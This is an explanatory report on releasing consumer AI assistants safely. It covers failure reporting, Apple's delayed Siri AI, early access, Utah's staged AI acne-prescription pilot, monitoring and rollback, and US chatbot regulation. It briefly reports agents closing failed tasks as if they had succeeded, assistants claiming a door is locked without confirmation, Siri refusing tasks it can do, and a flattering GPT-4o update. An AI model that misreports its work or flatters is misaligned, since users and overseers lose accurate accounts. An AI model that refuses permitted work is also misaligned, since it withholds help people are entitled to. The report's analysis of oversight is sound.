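An assistant may say that it has locked the door when it has only sent the command, or when the lock's online service has accepted the command but the bolt hasn't moved. The assistant should therefore read the lock's sensor before it says "the front door is locked". If it gets no reading, it should say "I sent the command, but I can't confirm that the door is locked". Checking the sensor adds a second or two, and many cheap devices have no sensor. A speaker with a screen can give the same assurance without speech by showing a list of timers taken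 directly from the timer service.

Better reporting of failures could make a large difference, because people can retry a failed task only if they notice that it failed. In the Thinkingbox tests, agents often ended failed tasks with a normal closing message.

Delays can cause mistakes too. podfeet found that Siri took five to ten seconds to pass on the garage command and sometimes didn't register it. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, reports a similar fault, in which the listening indicator appears and Siri then goes silent. People who hear nothing tend to repeat themselves. If the command means "open the door", repeating it does no harm, but if it means "press the button", repeating it may stop the door or close it again. Engineers can prevent this by making each command specify the final state. An immediate sound would also tell the user that the assistant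 had heard the command.

### Admitting limits, narrowing the scope and handing over

When an assistant can't complete a request, saying "I can't do that" keeps the user from believing it was done. But Siri, which normally sent podfeet's messages through the Telegram app, had recently started saying at times that it couldn't. Users who believe such a refusal may give up on a feature that works. Code can reduce these errors by checking the request against the list of available tools before letting the model refuse.

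An assistant can be right that it can't do something and still suggest a bad alternative. When podfeet wanted to dictate notes with pauses, Siri said it couldn't switch on Voice Control, an accessibility feature, but explained how to use it. The resulting note was almost entirely nonsense. Companies should test the alternatives their assistants suggest as well as the refusals.

A narrower product avoids some mistakes completely. Amazon's film search, for example, can't invent a film because it shows only titles from the catalogue. In 2025 Meta said its chatbots would stop discussing self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and romance with teenagers and would direct them to expert resources, according to SQ Magazine (2025). This is a disadvantage for teenagers who would have talked to a chatbot but won't call a helpline.

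Companies also have commercial reasons to widen a product's scope. In Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025), Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that using a chatbot as a therapist was reasonable but that building for this was not Apple's main aim. A year later, Apple was promoting a Siri that could answer questions on virtually any topic.

Handing users over to a person is expensive at this scale. If 0.15% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each needed a 20-minute conversation with a trained person, that would take 600,000 hours a week, or 20,000 people each working 30 hours. People make mistakes too, as the doctors in Wu and colleagues' trial did. A handover helps most when the person can do something the software can't, such as examining a rash or knocking on a door. A home assistant could call a chosen relative when someone doesn't respond to a reminder about heart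 medicine. This would cost the company little, but the call reveals private information to the relative and fails if the relative is asleep.

### Apple's postponed Siri

Apple promised a more capable Siri in June 2024. Federighi told Tom's Guide that the company had planned two versions of the underlying design. The first was already working, and Apple expected to release it by December or, failing that, the following spring. Engineers spent months extending it to more actions in apps, but it never became good enough. In spring 2025 Apple announced a delay and moved to the second design. Apple again had no new Siri to release at that June's conference, and one analyst called the event a "dud" (Fortune, 2025).

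Apple released Siri AI, its new version of Siri, to developers in June 2026 with a waiting list (Christoffel, 2026, *iOS 27 beta has a waitlist for accessing new Siri AI*). It began the general release on 14 September (Apple, 2026). Siri AI was still labelled a "beta" and worked only in English, according to Gizmodo. Apple added languages on 26 October and began selling HomeView, a display for the home, on 13 November. On its *macOS 27* page, Apple says that Siri AI would not reach iPhones and iPads in the European Union with that release, and blames the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. That part of the delay had a legal cause, so it is little evidence of how well the product works.

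Early reviewers were impressed. David Pogue, who had earlier found that Alexa+ got about half of 135 tasks right, tested the released Siri on 125 tasks and called it "*so* much better than you think" in *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026). Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agreed that it works well and thought its few failures showed that it needed to connect to more apps, such as Health. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, rated the underlying models below those of competitors but saw a great advantage in Siri's access to the user's apps and personal information. When podfeet asked about a past donation, Siri found the thank-you email in a second or two.

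Some simple commands have worked less well. *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal* (Heer, 2026) describes the new Siri as very capable but says it takes several seconds to pause audio. Persaud found that the phone often answered when the user was speaking to the watch, as it did with the old Siri. iMore's *Apple HomeView's first few days* (2026) reports that some early owners on Reddit were still trying to get a timer to work, though iMore had not verified their claims.

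Alexa+ similarly improved most at free-form requests and had trouble with some old commands. Apple still had that problem after waiting two years. Its first design would presumably have been worse, since Apple rejected it. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the second design and how much from language models getting better in the meantime.

### The case for waiting and the case for early access

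A company that delays a release leaves customers with an assistant whose faults they already know. It also avoids releasing a design that later updates can't repair, which was Federighi's stated reason for dropping the first design. A bad release can put people off for years. Heer's biggest difficulty was remembering that Siri could now do things, after fifteen years of it not reliably living up to Apple's marketing, and Snell reports the same habit. But Apple had advertised the new features before they worked, so it put some people off anyway.

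Amazon and Google released their new assistants to the public in early access and improved them during that period. Early access exposes an assistant to accents, oddly named lamps and old accounts that no test team would think of. Simulated users can't replace real customers because they are too cooperative. Delaying a release also prolongs the problems of people whom the old product served badly, such as the five-year-old whom the old Alexa kept misunderstanding. Google's speakers became faster during early access, but the evidence that they became more reliable is weaker.

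One objection to early access is that one person's decision to sign up affects everyone in the home, including children and guests who haven't agreed to test anything. Volunteers are also likely to be more patient than other customers, so the results can make the product look better than it is.

Early access is easiest to defend for mistakes that people notice and can reverse, such as playing the wrong song. It is a poor way to find out how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager, who may not recognise a bad reply or be able to undo its effects. Apple's approach was closer to its competitors' than the delay suggests, since Pogue had used a beta all summer and the September release was still called a beta. That label warns customers, but it doesn't limit how many of them a fault can affect, as the June waiting list did.

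### Utah's acne prescriptions

A state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets Nolla Health's AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

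If 1% of the system's prescriptions are seriously wrong, the physician should see about one such error among the first 100 patients and can stop it. There is a 37% chance of seeing none, so a clean first stage rules out only error rates above about 3%. The next 400 patients should include about four errors, which reach patients before the physician sees them. The chance that all 500 prescriptions are free of serious errors is below 1%, so the physician will almost certainly have found the problem after reviewing all 500.

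Weekly samples are a much weaker check. Suppose the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week and the physician checked 50. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, the sample would include an error in about 40% of weeks. If one in 1,000 were wrong, an error would take about 20 weeks on average to appear in the sample, and by then about 20 patients would have received a wrong prescription. Sampling is acceptable here partly because a mistake with an acne cream is usually mild and the patient can stop using it.

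These figures assume that the physician recognises every error. Someone who has approved 95 good prescriptions may look less carefully at the 96th, much as doctors dismiss frequent alerts. The company could measure this by inserting a few deliberately wrong prescriptions that never reach a patient. A reviewer who sees only the system's records would also miss a symptom that the patient forgot to mention. The pilot was two months old in early December 2026, too new to show how well the stages work.

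### The same stages in a home

A company could release a household assistant in a similar way. Most commands need no approval, because turning on the wrong lamp is less trouble than being asked to confirm the command. The hypothetical scheme below covers locks, outgoing messages and medicine reminders.

| Stage | Prescriptions in Utah | Household assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first | First 100 patients | 100 homes; an adult approves each action on a screen |
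| Review afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | 1,000 homes; the assistant acts at once, and staff check its records the next day |
| Sampling | Weekly sample | All homes; staff check a weekly random sample and actions that users reversed or repeated |

If each home gives one such command a day, 100 homes produce 700 a week and would reach 3,000 in a little over four weeks. If none of those failed, that would be enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. In the second stage, 1,000 homes would produce 30,000 commands in the same time, enough to rule out a rate above one in 10,000 if none failed. Commands from one home resemble each other, so the evidence would be somewhat weaker than if every command were independent.

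The adult in the first stage knows better than any outside reviewer what they meant, but they may tap "approve" without reading. In the second stage, staff need the request, the tool call and the device's final state. Text is usually enough, so they don't need recordings of the home. Volunteers would still have to agree to let strangers read about their medicines.

The company should also decide in advance which errors would move the product back a stage. If the assistant unlocks one door by mistake, the company might require approvals again in every home, while several reminders set for the wrong day might only delay the next stage. Like ordinary early access, this scheme limits how many homes have the new assistant, but it also limits what the assistant can do in those homes without permission.

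### Monitoring, rollback and the old version

Some faults appear only after release. In August 2026 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began sending people gibberish, mainly on the Grok Lite web platform. xAI acknowledged a temporary bug and has since fixed it, according to the machine-written summary in OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users*, which gives no cause. Gibberish is one of the easiest faults to catch, because users complain and software can count replies that contain few real words, but neither method would catch a fluent reply that gives the wrong dose of a drug.

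A company can look for less obvious faults by tracking what users do after a response, such as repeating a command. If people normally repeat 5% of their commands, a sample of 10,000 commands should include about 500 repeats, and chance alone would rarely change that number by more than about 45. A new version with 600 repeats should therefore be investigated. This method won't detect a fault that affects one command in 100,000, or a wrong answer that the user believes, so staff still have to read a sample of conversations.

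Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, can end a fault, as it did when OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in about a day. But its value depends on how many people the new version has already reached. In an invented example, a product has 100 million conversations a day, and a fault causes harm in one of every 100,000. If the company releases the new version to everyone and takes three days to find and reverse the fault, harm occurs in 3,000 conversations. If it releases the version to only 1% of users, harm occurs in ten conversations a day. With so few complaints, the company might take 11 days to find the fault, but the total would be only 110.

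Restoring the old model doesn't undo everything the new one did. A false note in a chatbot's memory or a reminder set for the wrong day will remain unless the company recorded which version created it.

If the old version stays available, customers can switch back themselves, as Kevin Roose did with Alexa. The company then has to maintain and secure two systems, which is one reason to set an end date, as Google has for Assistant. The old version can also be more dangerous, as GPT-4o was by OpenAI's own figures. It is sensible to keep old timer software available for a few years, but perhaps not an old companion model.

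Publishing incidents helps people who don't yet know they are affected. podfeet reported to Apple that opening a past Siri conversation sometimes launched unrelated apps, and the fault was gone in macOS 27.2. A private report was enough for that bug. If the fault had silently deleted alarms, other users would have needed a public notice to know to check theirs. Companies have reasons not to publish, because a notice can attract lawsuits or help attackers. Whether publication reduces harm from consumer assistants is still a matter of judgement.

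### What the law requires

American law on these products deals mostly with emotional harm and children.

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots: crisis protocols, disclosures, limits for minors |
| Federal Trade Commission orders | Issued September 2025 | Information from seven chatbot companies |
| State attorneys general's inquiry into OpenAI | Investigation reported in 2026 | Effects on children, older people and other vulnerable users |
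| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | Confirmed October 2026 | Possible consumer protection violations by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Virginia's policy options | Published August 2026, not binding | Design, risk assessments and incident reports |

California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. For users the company knows are minors, it also bars sexually explicit material and requires a reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, says many advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry won exemptions, including one for smart speakers. The statute limits that exemption to speakers that don't sustain a relationship across several interactions, so it may not cover an assistant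 with a long memory.

New York passed a narrower law earlier in 2025, and governors in 16 states signed chatbot bills in the first seven months of 2026. Several proposals followed California's model. JCOTS notes that phrases such as "reasonable efforts" remain vague, that no technical agency can clarify them, and that attorneys general often lack the staff to enforce the laws. Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August, although the House had approved the KIDS Act, which would require break reminders and crisis resources for minors. California's law doesn't require companies to show before release that their reminders work or that their chatbots pass a particular safety test.

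The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI in September 2025. The agency asked how they test and monitor their chatbots and how they make money from the time people spend using them, SQ Magazine reported. The orders require the companies to answer but not to change anything.

In 2026, the FTC reportedly subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The subpoenas are part of an investigation into possible violations. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how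 it designs its models.

New York and California lead the states' inquiry into OpenAI. New York Attorney General Letitia James subpoenaed documents on advertising, user retention, health data, and the company's internal policies for its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI said it would engage constructively and that current versions of ChatGPT protect minors better.

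The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which can mean judging a product against the company's own advertising. Florida used a similar argument when it sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company promoted ChatGPT in a way that leads ordinary people to believe the chatbot has clinical expertise. A company that promises less is therefore safer in court, and its customers have a better idea of what to check.

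Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study. The commission's report suggests crisis protocols, break reminders every two hours for all users, and an easy way to leave a conversation. By default, chatbots would flatter less and avoid presenting themselves as human, for example by not using personal pronouns. Companies would file risk assessments and report incidents to the state.

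JCOTS acknowledges that there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. It recommends acting anyway, because voluntary commitments did little to reduce the harms of social media and a lack of public data delayed the response. But a law can lock in a measure that doesn't work, and break reminders and rules about pronouns are plausible but unproven. OpenAI's own tests suggest that companies can improve replies in a crisis, though the company hasn't shown that users are better off as a result. Incident reports are easier to justify, since they would be useful even if current theories about design are wrong. JCOTS also proposes reviewing the data after a year.

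The report proposes replacing exemptions for whole product types with exemptions based on risk. A company could qualify by showing that its safeguards work, or by building a chatbot that can neither continue a conversation for more than three hours nor resume it later from memory. A kitchen speaker that forgets each conversation might then be exempt, but if it had a long memory, its maker would have to show that its safeguards work.
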